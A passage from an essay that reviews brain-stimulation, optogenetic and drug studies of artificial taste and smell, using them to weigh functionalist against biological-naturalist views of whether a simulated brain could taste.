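*Future therapeutic strategies for olfactory disorders* (Gunder, Dörig and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of electrical stimulation in the nose, which raise the same doubt. In the 1880s Aronsohn placed electrodes in the noses of four people, and two of them smelled something like a match. In 1973 Uziel tested 21 people with two kinds of electrode. When he used plain silver as the positive electrode, five people smelled almonds and three smelled burning. Participants also reported smelling vanilla and pus. A silver electrode coated with silver chloride produced only burning and stinging sensations, which travel through a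 different nerve from smells. The plain electrode had probably turned chloride in the nasal fluid into chlorine, which the participants may have smelled.

Later attempts mostly failed. Ishimaru and colleagues recorded electrical responses on the scalp when they stimulated the smell-sensing lining of the nose in five people, but nobody smelled anything. Straschill and colleagues did produce foul smells, but only in three patients with epilepsy, whose seizures already involved smells. In 2016 Weiss and colleagues stimulated several positions in the noses of 60 volunteers, none of whom reported a smell.

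Gunder and colleagues nonetheless conclude that most of these studies show that a current applied to the lining of the nose can produce a smell. That seems to overstate the evidence, since the largest study found no such effect and chlorine may explain Uziel's results.

Weiss and colleagues also scanned 20 people's brains during stimulation. The current activated the primary olfactory cortex without producing any smell, though it made the smells of rose and chocolate less pleasant. Electrical activity in the right part of the brain is therefore not enough for a person to smell something. People have roughly 370 types of smell receptor, and each odour excites a particular combination of them. A current excites cells of every type it reaches, so it may rarely produce a pattern that the brain treats as an odour.

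### The olfactory bulb

An electric current that reaches the olfactory bulb can bypass the receptor cells. In the 1950s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper stimulated the bulb in five patients who were awake during epilepsy surgery. The patients reported unpleasant smells, such as burnt rubber and manure.

Eric Holbrook and colleagues at Massachusetts Eye and Ear used electrical stimulation to make people perceive smells without opening the skull, as reported in ENTtoday's *Electrical Stimulation in the Nose Induces Sense of Smell* (2019). Their five participants, aged 43 to 72, could smell normally and had had sinus operations that gave access to the thin bone beneath the brain. The researchers placed an electrode at three positions along this bone and applied currents of 1 to 20 milliamps at about three pulses a second. Three of the five smelled something,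 and their descriptions included onion, antiseptic, sour and fruity.

The researchers then medically removed the sense of smell of the people who had responded and stimulated them again, and the smells returned. If the current had worked by releasing something like chlorine, these people should no longer have been able to smell it. Holbrook's experiment is therefore much better evidence than Uziel's that a person can smell something without an odorous substance.

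But only three people responded, and the evidence is their own reports. The team also checked scalp recordings for a brain response that matched these reports but found none. This does not prove that the smells were imaginary, but it leaves the result without an independent check. A larger group would help.

Williams reports in *Zapping the Olfactory Bulb Produces Phantom Smells* that the researchers hope for a device that would restore smell as a cochlear implant restores hearing. Cochlear implants support the argument from electrical signals better than anything yet achieved with taste. A small digital processor turns sound into pulses of current, and electrodes in the inner ear deliver them to the nerve, bypassing the damaged cells that normally detect sound. Hundreds of thousands of people hear speech this way. But the processor supplies only the input, and a living nerve and brain do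 everything after that.

#### Smells from ultrasound

In 2025 a small group reported on its own website, in *We Induced Smells With Ultrasound*, that it had produced smells in two of its members. Focused ultrasound acts on neurons by pressure rather than electric current. The group pressed an ultrasound probe against the forehead and aimed it down at the olfactory bulb, about 4 centimetres away. Each person experienced strong smells of garbage and of a wood fire, and weaker impressions of fresh air and of the ozone near an air ionizer.

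Moving the focus by about 3.5 millimetres changed the sensation from fresh air to burning. In a blind trial, one member of the group chose where to aim, and another named the smell while listening to loud music so that he could not hear the probe. The group's report links to a video of the trial but gives no count of right and wrong answers.

If the result is real, producing a smell does not require an electric current, and any method that makes the right neurons fire might work. The evidence is weak at present. The participants knew which smells to expect, and the smells were strongest when they sniffed gently, as real smells in the room would have been. The group admits that some accompanying feelings, such as tingling on the face, were probably a placebo effect. No independent laboratory has repeated the experiment.

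### Tastes from the insula

Doctors place electrodes in the brains of some people with epilepsy for a week or more to find where their seizures begin before operating. They also pass brief currents between neighbouring contacts on the electrodes and ask the patient what they notice. A strong enough pulse makes nearby neurons fire without any signal from the tongue, the taste nerves or the brainstem.

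Tastes are an uncommon result of stimulation, even in the insula. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that Penfield produced sensations or movements by stimulating 82 points on the insula in 36 patients. Most involved the stomach or feelings such as tingling and warmth, and a "strange taste" was only one of many effects.

The best-known modern study comes from Laure Mazzola and colleagues at the University Hospital of Saint-Étienne in France. *Taste, Smell, and the Insular Cortex* (Karceski, 2017) summarises it. Between 1997 and 2015, the team stimulated the insula 651 times in 221 patients, at 50 pulses a second for up to five seconds. Patients felt or did something in response to 550 of the stimulations, most often feeling pain, warmth or another bodily sensation. They reported 15 tastes and 6 smells.

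Zinn, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Interoceptive Human Insular Lobe Function through Intraoperative Cortical Stimulation*, mistakenly give 550 as the number of patients who responded to stimulation of the insula, more than twice as many as took part. They also report a figure of 84 per cent, which is 550 of the 651 stimulations, so the 550 appears to count stimulations that produced a response.

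In *Responses of Chemosensory Perception to Stimulation of the Human Brain*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2022) reported the effects of stimulating 21,661 places, inside and outside the insula, in 302 patients. Only 53 places produced a taste, a smell or chemical irritation, such as the burn of chilli, and 37 of them were in the insula. A place in the insula was about 22 times as likely to produce one of these sensations as a place elsewhere.

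Josef Parvizi's team at Stanford University used the strictest controls. They stimulated 342 pairs of neighbouring contacts in 50 people, and taste or smell occurred at seven pairs, in six people (Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues, *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, preprint, March 2026). The team counted a sensation only if it came back when they repeated the stimulation, grew stronger with the current, and never occurred during sham trials, in which the equipment delivered no current. The patients could not see the researchers' faces and did not know which trials were shams.

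| Study | People stimulated in the insula | Stimulations or places | Taste or smell responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazzola and colleagues | 221 | 651 stimulations | 21 | 3.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 163 | 2,051 places | 37, including irritation | 1.8% |
| Parvizi and colleagues | 50 | 342 pairs of contacts | 7 | 2.0% |

The three teams counted slightly different things, but their results are close. Stimulating the insula with an electric current does produce a taste or smell, but only rarely.

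#### Why are the tastes so rare and so vague?

The tastes are also rarely ones people would recognise from a meal. Karceski writes that most of Mazzola's patients found them unpleasant and could not identify them beyond calling them, for example, "nasty", "acidic", "metallic" or "salty". Many patients were unsure whether they were tasting or smelling. Neither Karceski nor Zinn and colleagues list a sweet taste. Smells produced by stimulating the insula are similar. *Insula and Olfaction* (Roy-Côté, Zahal and colleagues, 2021) cites descriptions such as ether, chlorine and a sickly smell like medicine.

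The size of the electrodes may be one reason. In Parvizi's study each contact was about 2.3 millimetres long, and a single cubic millimetre of human cortex contains well over ten thousand neurons. If each taste depends on a different pattern of activity across many intermingled cells, as some brain-imaging studies suggest, a current that makes neighbouring cells fire together would seldom reproduce the pattern for sugar. In mice, researchers can use light to choose more precisely which neurons fire. Another possible reason is that doctors place electrodes where they expect seizures to begin, which may not be where stimulation would produce a taste.

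Stimulating the insula rarely produces a taste, but the parts that produce none may still be involved in tasting. A part of the brain can contribute to what a person is doing even if stimulating it produces nothing they can report. Parvizi and colleagues found that stimulating 87 per cent of sites at the front of the insula produced no sensation, although the current was as strong as at the sites that did produce one. Yet the same region became active when patients had to notice an infrequent image.

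These results do not support the view that a simulated brain would lack feeling because it lacks chemistry. The people stimulated had all their brain chemistry, and a crude pattern of firing would be expected to fail to produce sweetness even so. The results also limit what opponents of this view can claim, because the studies show only that a current in the human brain can occasionally produce some taste, not that it can reproduce the taste of sugar.

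### Smells from elsewhere in the brain

Smells produced outside the insula are sometimes more specific. Gunder and colleagues describe a study by Bérard and colleagues of eight people with epilepsy. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, produced pleasant smells in five of them, including lemon, coffee, perfume and eucalyptus. In three of the five, changing the strength of the current changed the smell. A stronger current may make a different group of neurons fire, which would explain the change.

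Most other smells were unpleasant. Kumar and colleagues stimulated the brains of 16 children with epilepsy, and at least 11 smelled something when the current was near the olfactory bulb or the fibres leading from it. They usually described smoke or garbage, though two reported pleasant smells such as strawberries. In 1970 Nashold and Wilson reported that stimulating the thalamus produced smells including burnt rubber, chloroform, hay and cloves, as well as a vague smell that reminded one patient of South Dakota.

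The most recent report, *Stimulating and Recording Brain Signals in an Olfactory Context* (Mignot, Weise and colleagues, Dresden, July 2026), adds little. One patient smelled spinach when a current passed through his right amygdala, which receives fibres from the olfactory bulb. Another noticed a disgusting smell that he could not name after stimulation of the right temporal pole, which is not usually considered part of the main smell pathway. The number of patients in the stimulation session is given as four in the article's text but three in its table and discussion.

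The doctors gave each stimulation only once. Neither patient smelled anything when the current was stronger, or during sham trials. Neither smell would have met Parvizi's criteria, which required a sensation to be repeatable and to get stronger as the current increased. Mignot and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the stimulations would have helped rule out false positives. Both smells also occurred at one pulse a second, which is much less effective than 50 pulses a second at producing sensations in the insula (Rachidi, Minotti and colleagues, 2021, in *The Insula*).

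### Suggestion, epilepsy and the spread of current

People can easily persuade themselves that they smell something. In 1899 the chemist Edwin Slosson described pouring water from a bottle in front of an audience and asking people to raise a hand when the smell reached them. Within a minute, about three-quarters of them claimed to smell it. Similarly, a patient who knows that doctors are stimulating their brain, and who is asked about smell, might report one because they expect it.

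In Dresden, the doctors first asked patients to describe any sensation in their own words, then asked about each sense, including smell. They asked the specific questions partly because patients can briefly lose their memory during these sessions, but Mignot and colleagues recognise that the questions could have influenced the answers. Sham trials, in which the current is off, are the best protection against suggestion, because someone who merely expects a smell should report it then too. The seven responses at Stanford passed this test, so suggestion is unlikely to explain them.

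Epilepsy may also affect what people taste or smell during stimulation. Some people's seizures begin with a phantom taste or smell, and years of seizures may strengthen the connections that produce it. A current might then set off a pattern that a healthy brain would not have. Rachidi and colleagues report that most studies of the insula excluded sensations that resembled the patient's own seizures. In one study that included them, they made up 31 of the 139 responses.

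Parvizi and colleagues excluded electrode contacts in tissue where seizures began. They argue that their findings should apply to other people, because most of their patients had normal-looking insulas and epileptic tissue behaves normally between seizures. This is reasonable, but nobody can check it directly, since doctors don't put electrodes deep in healthy people's brains without a medical reason. Holbrook's participants had sinus disease, so epilepsy cannot explain the smells they reported.

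The experience may also arise somewhere other than where the current enters the brain. Mignot and colleagues explain that stimulation mainly excites axons, the long fibres of neurons, which then carry impulses in both directions. The current in the temporal pole may have produced its smell by activating the amygdala. Parvizi and colleagues make the same point about the insula. This affects the argument about chemistry because signals usually have to cross synapses to reach distant regions, and most synapses are chemical.

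### What follows about chemistry

A person can have a taste or smell when no tastant or odorous substance is causing it. The best evidence comes from Holbrook's findings in people who had lost their sense of smell and from the insula responses that passed Parvizi's tests. In the insula, an electric current produced tastes without a tastant in the mouth. So the absence of sugar in a computer does not by itself show that a simulated brain could not taste sugar.

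This conclusion applies only to a single occasion, because everyone in these studies had eaten real food throughout their brain's development. The experiments cannot show whether a current would produce a taste in someone who had never tasted anything. A critic could argue that experience of real tastants is necessary at some point in life. That would be a problem for a simulated newborn, but not obviously for a simulation copied from an adult brain.

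Electrical stimulation leaves the brain's own chemistry in place. A neuron that fires because of an electrode still moves ions and releases transmitters as usual. Neuromodulators are present throughout, and the patient's blood supplies glucose and oxygen. The electrode replaces only the events that normally make the neuron fire.

Functionalists and biological naturalists therefore expect the same results. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence, makes this precise:

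new odds = old odds × P(taste | functionalism) / P(taste | biological naturalism)

Suppose that a current produces a taste at about 2 per cent of places in the insula. We have no reason to expect more or fewer under functionalism than under biological naturalism, because the current excites a living brain in both cases. The probability that stimulation produces a taste is therefore 0.02 under either view. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so someone who started with odds of two to one in favour of functionalism should keep those odds.

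The results also don't rule out the specific proposals about biology. Block suggested that feeling might need signals that switch between electrical and chemical forms, and signals in stimulated neurons still do this. Seth emphasizes metabolism, and the stimulated cells are alive and maintaining themselves. Damasio can point out that the patients still had bodies.

The same kind of current produces a taste in one part of the insula, a feeling of heat in another and nothing in a third. What the person experiences therefore depends on which neurons the current excites and how they connect to the rest of the brain, so it is misleading to say that these experiments show taste to be electrical. The results suggest, as functionalists hold, that the quality of a taste depends on the brain's organisation. But the places compared have much the same chemistry, so the results cannot show that this organisation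 would be enough to produce a taste without that chemistry. Nor is a simulated brain more likely to taste because computers run on electricity, since the computer's voltages do not follow those of the neurons it simulates.

Testing whether taste needs the brain's chemistry would require removing some of that chemistry while preserving the pattern of firing. In a hypothetical experiment, doctors would block every chemical synapse within a patient's gustatory cortex and use tiny electrodes to make each neuron there fire exactly when it would have fired in response to sugar. If the patient still reported sweetness, chemical signalling within that region would probably be unnecessary for the taste. This result would be evidence against Block's view if he thought that sweetness depended on synapses in that region, but not against Seth's, because the neurons would still be alive.

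Even then, the signals leaving the region would have to cross ordinary synapses to reach the areas that let the patient notice the taste and talk about it, so a critic could say that the necessary chemistry was there. Blocking those synapses too would require more electrodes, and eventually a device in place of every synapse in the brain. The experiment would then be very close to Ruth's surgery, and her report that the water tasted sweet would be open to the same doubts as before.

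## Artificial tastes and smells in mice

An electrode in a patient's brain excites any neuron near it, along with fibres passing through. In animals, researchers can be more selective by using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. They usually use channelrhodopsin, a protein from green algae that forms an ion channel and opens in blue light. A harmless virus carries its gene into neurons, which build the channel into their membranes. When the laser is on, positive ions flow in and the neurons fire. Neighbouring neurons without the channel do not respond directly to the light.

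Researchers target particular neurons by injecting the virus where those neurons are, or by adding DNA that works only in one type of cell. As with an electrode, the brain's own chemistry stays in place. A mouse can't describe what it feels, but researchers can train it in advance to signal which taste it has recognised.

### Light on the sweet and bitter fields

*Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals* (Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on two patches of the mouse gustatory cortex about 2 millimetres apart. Earlier imaging had linked one patch to sweet substances and the other to bitter ones. The researchers put the light-sensitive protein channelrhodopsin into one patch or the other and shone light on it while the mice were awake.

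One test used a box with two chambers. In half-hour sessions, twice a day for about a week, the laser flashed whenever the mouse was in one of the chambers. After each session, the researchers switched the laser off and measured how long the mouse spent in each chamber over five minutes. In the paper's examples, a mouse trained with light on its sweet field spent 73 per cent of the time in the laser chamber, and one trained with light on its bitter field spent 26 per cent. When the researchers moved the laser to the other chamber, the mice changed their preference. Fourteen mice that had received a fluorescent protein instead of channelrhodopsin showed no preference.

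Another test measured how often mice licked a water spout in five seconds. When touching the spout with the tongue triggered light on the bitter field, thirsty mice licked much less. Strong light also made them gape, and sometimes gag and try to clean their mouths, although there was nothing bitter to remove. Light on the sweet field made mice that were no longer very thirsty lick plain water eagerly, and it could overcome their dislike of quinine.

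| Test | Field lit | Mice | Effect of light | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chambers | Sweet | 13 | More time in the laser chamber | < 0.003 |
| Two chambers | Bitter | 15 | Less time in the laser chamber | < 0.005 |
| Licking water | Sweet | 31 | More licks | < 0.00005 |
| Licking water | Bitter | 34 | Fewer licks | < 0.000000000004 |
| Licking water, taste-blind mice | Sweet | 10 | More licks | 0.001 |
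| Licking water, taste-blind mice | Bitter | 9 | Fewer licks | < 0.00005 |
| Trained report | Sweet | 8 | Same response as to sweetener | < 0.0002 |
| Trained report | Bitter | 8 | Same response as to quinine | < 0.002 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the light had no effect. It does not measure the size of the effect, and the paper shows most group averages only in graphs.

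The taste-blind mice lacked TRPM5, the channel that sweet-sensing and bitter-sensing cells need, so they had never tasted anything sweet or bitter. Stimulating the sweet field still made them lick more, and stimulating the bitter field made them lick less. Mice therefore seem to be born with the connections needed at least for liking and disliking, which bears on the suggestion that a brain must experience real tastants before stimulation can produce a taste. But these mice could not learn to report a taste they had never had, so nobody knows whether light on the sweet field tasted sweet to them.

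Seeking or avoiding the light does not show that a mouse tasted anything. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a current in certain parts of the brain, and few people would call that a taste. Gaping isn't conclusive either, because animals still react to bitter substances in much the same way after surgeons disconnect their higher brain regions.

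### Training mice to report a taste

Peng and colleagues therefore trained thirsty mice to report what was on the spout. If a mouse sampled a drop of quinine or weak salt water, it had to keep licking to earn plain water. If the drop contained acesulfame K, an artificial sweetener, the mouse had to stop licking to avoid a puff of air to the eyelid. Mice like weak salt water and dislike quinine, so they could not solve the task just by judging whether the drop was pleasant.

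Once the mice were right at least 80 per cent of the time, the researchers gave them salt water while shining light on the sweet field. This light had earlier made the mice lick more, but now it made them stop, as they had learned to do for sweetener. One mouse licked in every trial with salt alone but in only 20 per cent of those with salt and light. The result was consistent across the group. With eight mice, an exact two-sided version of the researchers' test can give a P below 0.0002 only if every mouse licked less often with light than any mouse did without it.

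The mice might have stopped licking because salt with light was unfamiliar. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which mice had to lick for quinine and stop for sweetener and salt. Light on the bitter field made them lick, which confusion alone would not explain. But quinine was the only unpleasant substance in that test, so the mice might have been reporting that something was nasty without recognising it as bitter. Each test addresses the other's weakness but has one of its own.

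The researchers knew which mice were in which group, which can bias results, but software counted the licks. A more serious limitation is that the mice had only two possible responses, whereas Mazzola's patients could describe a taste in words, however vaguely. If light on the sweet field felt strange to a mouse, but slightly more like sweetener than like salt or quinine, the mouse would still have responded as if it were sweet. Unlike the chamber and licking tests, this task provides evidence that the two sensations are similar, but it cannot show how similar.

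### Recognising sweetness without liking it

Cabanac's volunteers could still taste sweetness after they had stopped enjoying it. Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, looked for a similar separation in the mouse brain. They traced fibres from the sweet and bitter fields to different parts of the amygdala, which helps give things emotional value. When they shone light on the ends of these fibres, the 24 mice stimulated on the sweet connection licked water more, and the 21 stimulated on the bitter connection licked it less.

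An impulse can also travel backwards along a fibre, so the light might have worked by exciting the cortex. To check, the researchers injected the amygdala with NBQX, a drug that blocks receptors for the transmitter glutamate. The light then had no effect on how much the mice licked until the drug wore off. The light presumably still made the fibres fire, but the impulses didn't affect licking unless they could cross chemical synapses. The effect therefore depended on brain chemistry, but a functionalist would expect this, because blocking a signal stops its effects whatever the signal consists of.

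Wang and colleagues then silenced the amygdala in four mice, using an engineered receptor that let a drug quieten neurons there. Light on the sweet field no longer made these mice lick more, but they could still identify tastes. In a box with three spouts, they sampled a drop from the middle spout and went left for sweet or right for bitter or water. Before the silencing, they went left in about 90 per cent of trials when they received plain water with light on the sweet field, and they still did so when the amygdala was silent. Eight other mice, tested with NBQX, could also still tell sweetener from quinine.

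This makes it less likely that the mice were only reporting that the light was pleasant. The three-spout test is also stronger evidence than Peng's task against the objection about unfamiliar stimuli, because a confused mouse would have had no particular reason to go left.

The man Damasio and Adolphs studied showed roughly the opposite pattern, preferring sugar water without recognising it as sweet. The two cases suggest that recognising a taste and liking it depend partly on different processes, though the man's brain damage was too extensive to show where his preference came from. But the mice that no longer liked sweetener might have sorted the drops correctly with little or no experience of sweetness, and their choices would have looked the same either way.

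The division between cortex and amygdala may not be clean. In *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding in gustatory cortex*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues interfered with the connections between the two regions, and groups of neurons in the gustatory cortex then represented how palatable a taste was less coherently. So the gustatory cortex also carries information about whether a taste is pleasant, and that information depends partly on the amygdala.

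### Do sweet and bitter have separate fields?

The name "sweet field" is accurate only if the neurons there respond mainly to sweet substances. Peng and colleagues chose the neurons by their position and did not test what each one responded to. If neurons for different tastes are mixed together, the laser would have excited some that normally respond to salt or bitter substances, or to touch.

Long and colleagues describe two theories of how the nervous system represents tastes. In the labelled-line theory, each taste has its own cells and its own pathway to the brain. In the combinatorial theory, most neurons respond to several tastes, and the pattern of activity across many neurons represents each taste.

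The review *Neuroscience of taste* favours labelled lines. Its evidence includes experiments on mice whose nerve fibres for sweetness connected to bitter-sensing cells, and the other way round. The mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. This is strong evidence about the nerves from the tongue, but the signals could mix at the several synapses they cross before reaching the cortex. Another review, *Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 and Taste Perception*, reports that imaging in animals found different spatial patterns for sweet, bitter, salty and sour tastes, but no region clearly specific to one taste.

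Peng and colleagues found some evidence that the sweet and bitter fields are separate. After they put quinine in a mouse's mouth, a chemical marker of recent activity appeared in the bitter field but not in the sweet field or between the two. However, the quinine was 20 times as concentrated as in the reporting task. Better evidence comes from injecting NBQX into one field at a time. Mice injected in the bitter field could no longer reliably identify bitter substances but still recognised sweet ones, and mice injected in the sweet field had the reverse problem. If the neurons for the two tastes were thoroughly mixed, the drug should have disrupted both.

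Wang and colleagues also lit the area between the fields in 14 mice. Six licked somewhat more, three showed no change and five licked somewhat less. The researchers think the virus had spread into one field or the other. A gradual change from one kind of neuron to the other could produce the same results.

The two fields therefore seem to do different things, but their neurons need not each respond to only one taste. The sweet field might contain a mixture of neurons and still affect the rest of the brain as sweetness usually does. The reporting tasks would then still show that the light resembled sweetness to the mice, but not that the brain has a set of neurons dedicated to sweetness.

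### Lighting one type of taste cell

On the tongue, researchers can choose cells by their genes instead of their position. Wilson, Vandenbeuch and Kinnamon (2019), in *Physiological and Behavioral Responses to Optogenetic Stimulation of PKD2L1+ Type III Taste Cells*, bred mice with channelrhodopsin in about half of their type III cells, which detect sour substances. Stimulating these cells with light has an advantage over electric taste in people, because light does not push ions towards the receptors or release acid.

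Blue light on the tongue produced signals in two of the taste nerves. A drug that blocks the nerves' ATP receptors stopped the signals that the researchers tested, so the light had replaced the acid but not ATP, the chemical messenger between the taste cells and the nerve. The researchers then gave thirsty mice a choice between a water bottle with flashing blue light in its spout and one with amber light, which does not excite these cells. The mice with channelrhodopsin slightly avoided the blue light, about as much as they avoided a very weak acid, while their littermates without it did not (10 mice in each group, P = 0.0057).

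In 2017 Zocchi, Wennemuth and Oka had reported almost the opposite. Their mice, which had channelrhodopsin in the same type of cell, kept licking a dry spout as long as it shone blue light on their tongues. The researchers concluded that the cells mainly detect water. Wilson and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger light than in their own bottle experiment, but their mice soon stopped licking, and in the first minute they licked the lit spout no more than an unlit one.

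The two groups added the gene in different ways. Wilson and colleagues suggest that their method may have missed a subtype of cell that detects water, or that the cells in the earlier mice contained more of the channel and were easier to excite. Without an explanation, nobody can tell from these experiments what the light tasted like. A mouse that avoids blue light might be tasting something sour, very salty, or unlike any natural taste. Training mice to report real tastes first, as Peng and colleagues did, would help narrow down the possibilities.

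### Artificial smells

Researchers can also control the order in which glomeruli, small clusters of fibres in the olfactory bulb, become active. Mice can notice very small signals there. The review *Illuminating odors* describes an experiment in which mice detected light that excited only one of their roughly 1,000 types of receptor cell.

In *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception*, Chong, Moroni and colleagues (2020) created complete artificial smells by lighting six spots on the olfactory bulb in a set order, and trained mice to recognise them. According to Science News' *How to make a mouse smell a smell that doesn’t actually exist*, each spot covered one to three glomeruli, and the mice answered by licking one of two spouts. The researchers then changed which spots they lit, or when, and measured how often the mice still recognised the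 smell.

Changes to the early spots in the sequence mattered most, and changes to later spots had only small effects. The timing of the spots relative to one another also mattered, but their timing relative to the mouse's sniffs made little difference. In a summary for NYU Langone, Chong and Moroni compare the sequence to the notes of a melody.

This may help explain why people mostly reported unpleasant smells, such as burnt rubber, when doctors stimulated their olfactory bulbs. A current excites many glomeruli at once, so it would lose any such order. A digital simulation should easily preserve it. Rebello, McTavish and colleagues (2014) found in *Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System* that mice could detect timing differences as small as 13 milliseconds, and a program that updates its neurons every millisecond works on a much finer scale.

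Peng's mice had learned to report real tastants before the researchers tested them with light. Chong's mice learned the artificial pattern itself. This gave the researchers excellent control over the signal, but they do not know what the pattern smelled like to the mice and have no evidence that it resembled any natural smell.

Chong and colleagues also wrote a simple computer model that compares each new sequence with a stored one, giving more weight to the early spots. It predicts how well the mice will recognise a changed pattern. Hardly anyone would think this model smells anything, even though it accounts for the mice's choices. So part of the reason to think the mice did smell something is that their brains are so much like ours. A simulated brain would share the organisation of those brains but not their chemistry.

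## How changing the brain's chemistry changes taste

Researchers can make neurons fire with an electrode or a laser while leaving the brain's own chemistry in place. They can also keep the sugar water the same and change the chemicals in the nervous system of the person or animal tasting it. If this changes the taste, that seems to support the view that feeling depends on chemistry.

### Noradrenaline in the mouse gustatory cortex

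Most of the cortex's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells whose activity rises with alertness and stress. In *Locus coeruleus activation transforms cortical taste representations*, Fan, To and Sciolino (2026) used light to stimulate these cells in awake mice while recording neurons in the gustatory cortex with a miniature microscope. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, which happens when a neuron fires.

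In each session, a tube delivered 96 drops of sugar, salt, citric acid or quinine solution to the mouse's mouth. Before half of the drops, the laser stimulated the locus coeruleus for half a second, and the drop arrived half a second later. The researchers then compared the trials with and without stimulation in several ways.

The researchers first looked at neurons whose response depended on which substance the mouse tasted. Of these, 20.8 per cent changed their response to at least one substance after stimulation. In three control mice, whose locus coeruleus cells did not respond to light, the figure was 2.88 per cent. The researchers ran several tests on each neuron, each with a 1 in 100 risk of a false positive, so a few per cent of neurons could show a change by chance. Some of the affected neurons responded more strongly and a similar number more weakly.

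Next, they trained a simple classifier to identify, from the neurons' activity, which substance the mouse had received, and tested it on trials left out of the training. The classifier was about equally accurate with and without stimulation, so stimulation had not made the tastes easier or harder to tell apart.

The tastes did, however, line up better with what mice like. In a licking test, other mice preferred sugar to salt, salt to citric acid, and citric acid to quinine. The researchers compared this ranking with the order of each neuron's responses, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

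τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four substances make six pairs. If a neuron responded most to sugar, then to salt, quinine and citric acid, every pair except quinine and citric acid would match the ranking, so τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The researchers ignored the sign of τ because a neuron that responds in the reverse order, from quinine down to sugar, follows the ranking just as closely. Among the affected neurons, the average absolute value of τ was higher after stimulation.

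The last measure covers all the affected neurons together. Each trial is represented as a point in a space with one coordinate for each neuron's activity. Fan and colleagues reduced this space to six dimensions and drew a line, which they called the palatability axis, from the average position of the two preferred substances, sugar and salt, to that of citric acid and quinine. Along this axis, sugar and quinine were 1.55 times as far apart after stimulation. Sugar stayed roughly where it was, while the other three substances moved towards the disliked end. The separation also grew when the researchers included all the taste-discriminating neurons. This did not necessarily help the classifier, because the tastes did not move further apart in the other directions that distinguish them.

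For many neurons, a simple rule described the change:

r′ = mr + a

Here r is the neuron's response to a substance without stimulation, r′ is its response with stimulation, and m and a are the same for all four substances. Suppose a neuron's response is 4 units to sugar and 2 to quinine, with m = 1.5 and a = −2. Stimulation would leave the response to sugar at 4 and lower the response to quinine to 1, so the gap would grow from 2 units to 3. Neurons that followed this kind of rule accounted for most of the widening. Other neurons' responses changed in ways that differed from one substance to another.

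More noradrenaline did not produce a larger effect. Steady laser stimulation of the locus coeruleus, at five pulses a second, released more noradrenaline than the short bursts did, but it affected only about 10 to 12 per cent of the neurons and did not widen the separation. The steady stimulation also continued while the mice were tasting, so the difference might come from the timing as well as the pattern.

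Fan and colleagues did not test whether stimulation changed the mice's behaviour, so nobody knows whether quinine tasted worse to the mice. They also did not block noradrenaline receptors to check that noradrenaline caused the changes. It probably did, but cells in the locus coeruleus can release other transmitters too, and some of the effect may have reached the gustatory cortex through the thalamus or amygdala.

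### Antidepressants and faint tastes

Unlike mice, people can report what they taste. In *Human Taste Thresholds Are Modulated by Serotonin and Noradrenaline*, Heath, Melichar and colleagues (2006) tested healthy volunteers before and after they took antidepressants. According to Patient Care's *There Is Accounting for Taste in Treatment of Depression*, twelve men and eight women took 20 milligrams of paroxetine, which raises serotonin levels, 4 milligrams of reboxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, or a placebo on three occasions. The researchers told them which taste to expect but not how strong it would be, and measured the weakest solution they could recognise. Two hours after taking the drugs, the volunteers recognised some tastes at much lower concentrations, while the placebo had no effect.

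Taste buds also contain serotonin and noradrenaline, so these results may not show that brain chemistry changes taste. According to Scientific American's *A Taste Sensitivity Test Could Determine the Appropriate Antidepressant*, two of the researchers, Lucy Donaldson and Jan Melichar, think the drugs acted mainly in the taste buds. If so, the drugs changed the signal before it reached the brain, much as adding sugar to the solution would.

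Putting the drug directly on the tongue tests this idea. O'Driscoll, McRobie and colleagues (2008, *Serotonin-specific reuptake inhibitors (SSRI) blunt bitter taste acutely (minutes)*) did this with paroxetine and found that people became worse at recognising bitterness within minutes. Paroxetine tastes bitter, so the volunteers' tongues might have adapted to bitterness. Browning, Bryant and colleagues (2010, *Peripheral serotonin specific reuptake inhibitors (SSRI) acutely blunt sweet taste*) therefore tested sweet and salty solutions.

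| Drug | How people took it | Time until test | Change in the weakest solution recognised | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | Swallowed | 2 hours | Sweet 27% lower, bitter 53% lower | Heath and colleagues |
| Reboxetine | Swallowed | 2 hours | Bitter 39% lower, sour 22% lower | Heath and colleagues |
| Paroxetine | On the tongue | 15 minutes | Bitter 54% higher (39% lower after placebo) | O'Driscoll and colleagues |
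| Paroxetine | On the tongue | 10 minutes | Sweet 17% higher and salt 47% lower than after placebo | Browning and colleagues |

A lower figure means people recognised a weaker solution. Browning and colleagues conclude that adaptation to bitterness cannot explain all the effects, and the salt result supports this. The sweet result is weaker because only ten people took part and a lingering bitter taste could mask a faint sweet one.

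*Glutamate May Be an Efferent Transmitter That Elicits Inhibition* reports that serotonin released in mouse taste buds inhibits the cells that detect sweet and bitter substances, so they release less ATP. That would explain why paroxetine on the tongue blunts sweet and bitter tastes, but not why swallowing it has the opposite effect two hours later. O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the later effect may arise in the brain, or that taste buds may respond differently to the drug after a few hours.

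### Lowering serotonin in the brain

In *Effects of Acute Tryptophan Depletion on Human Taste Perception*, Smith, Trotter and colleagues tried to change serotonin in the brain without changing it in the tongue. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. On one visit, 25 women drank a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, which reduces how much tryptophan reaches the brain. On another, they drank the same mixture with tryptophan added. Neither the women nor the researchers knew which drink was which.

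About six hours later, the women tasted solutions of different strengths. Those above the detection threshold gave these average ratings:

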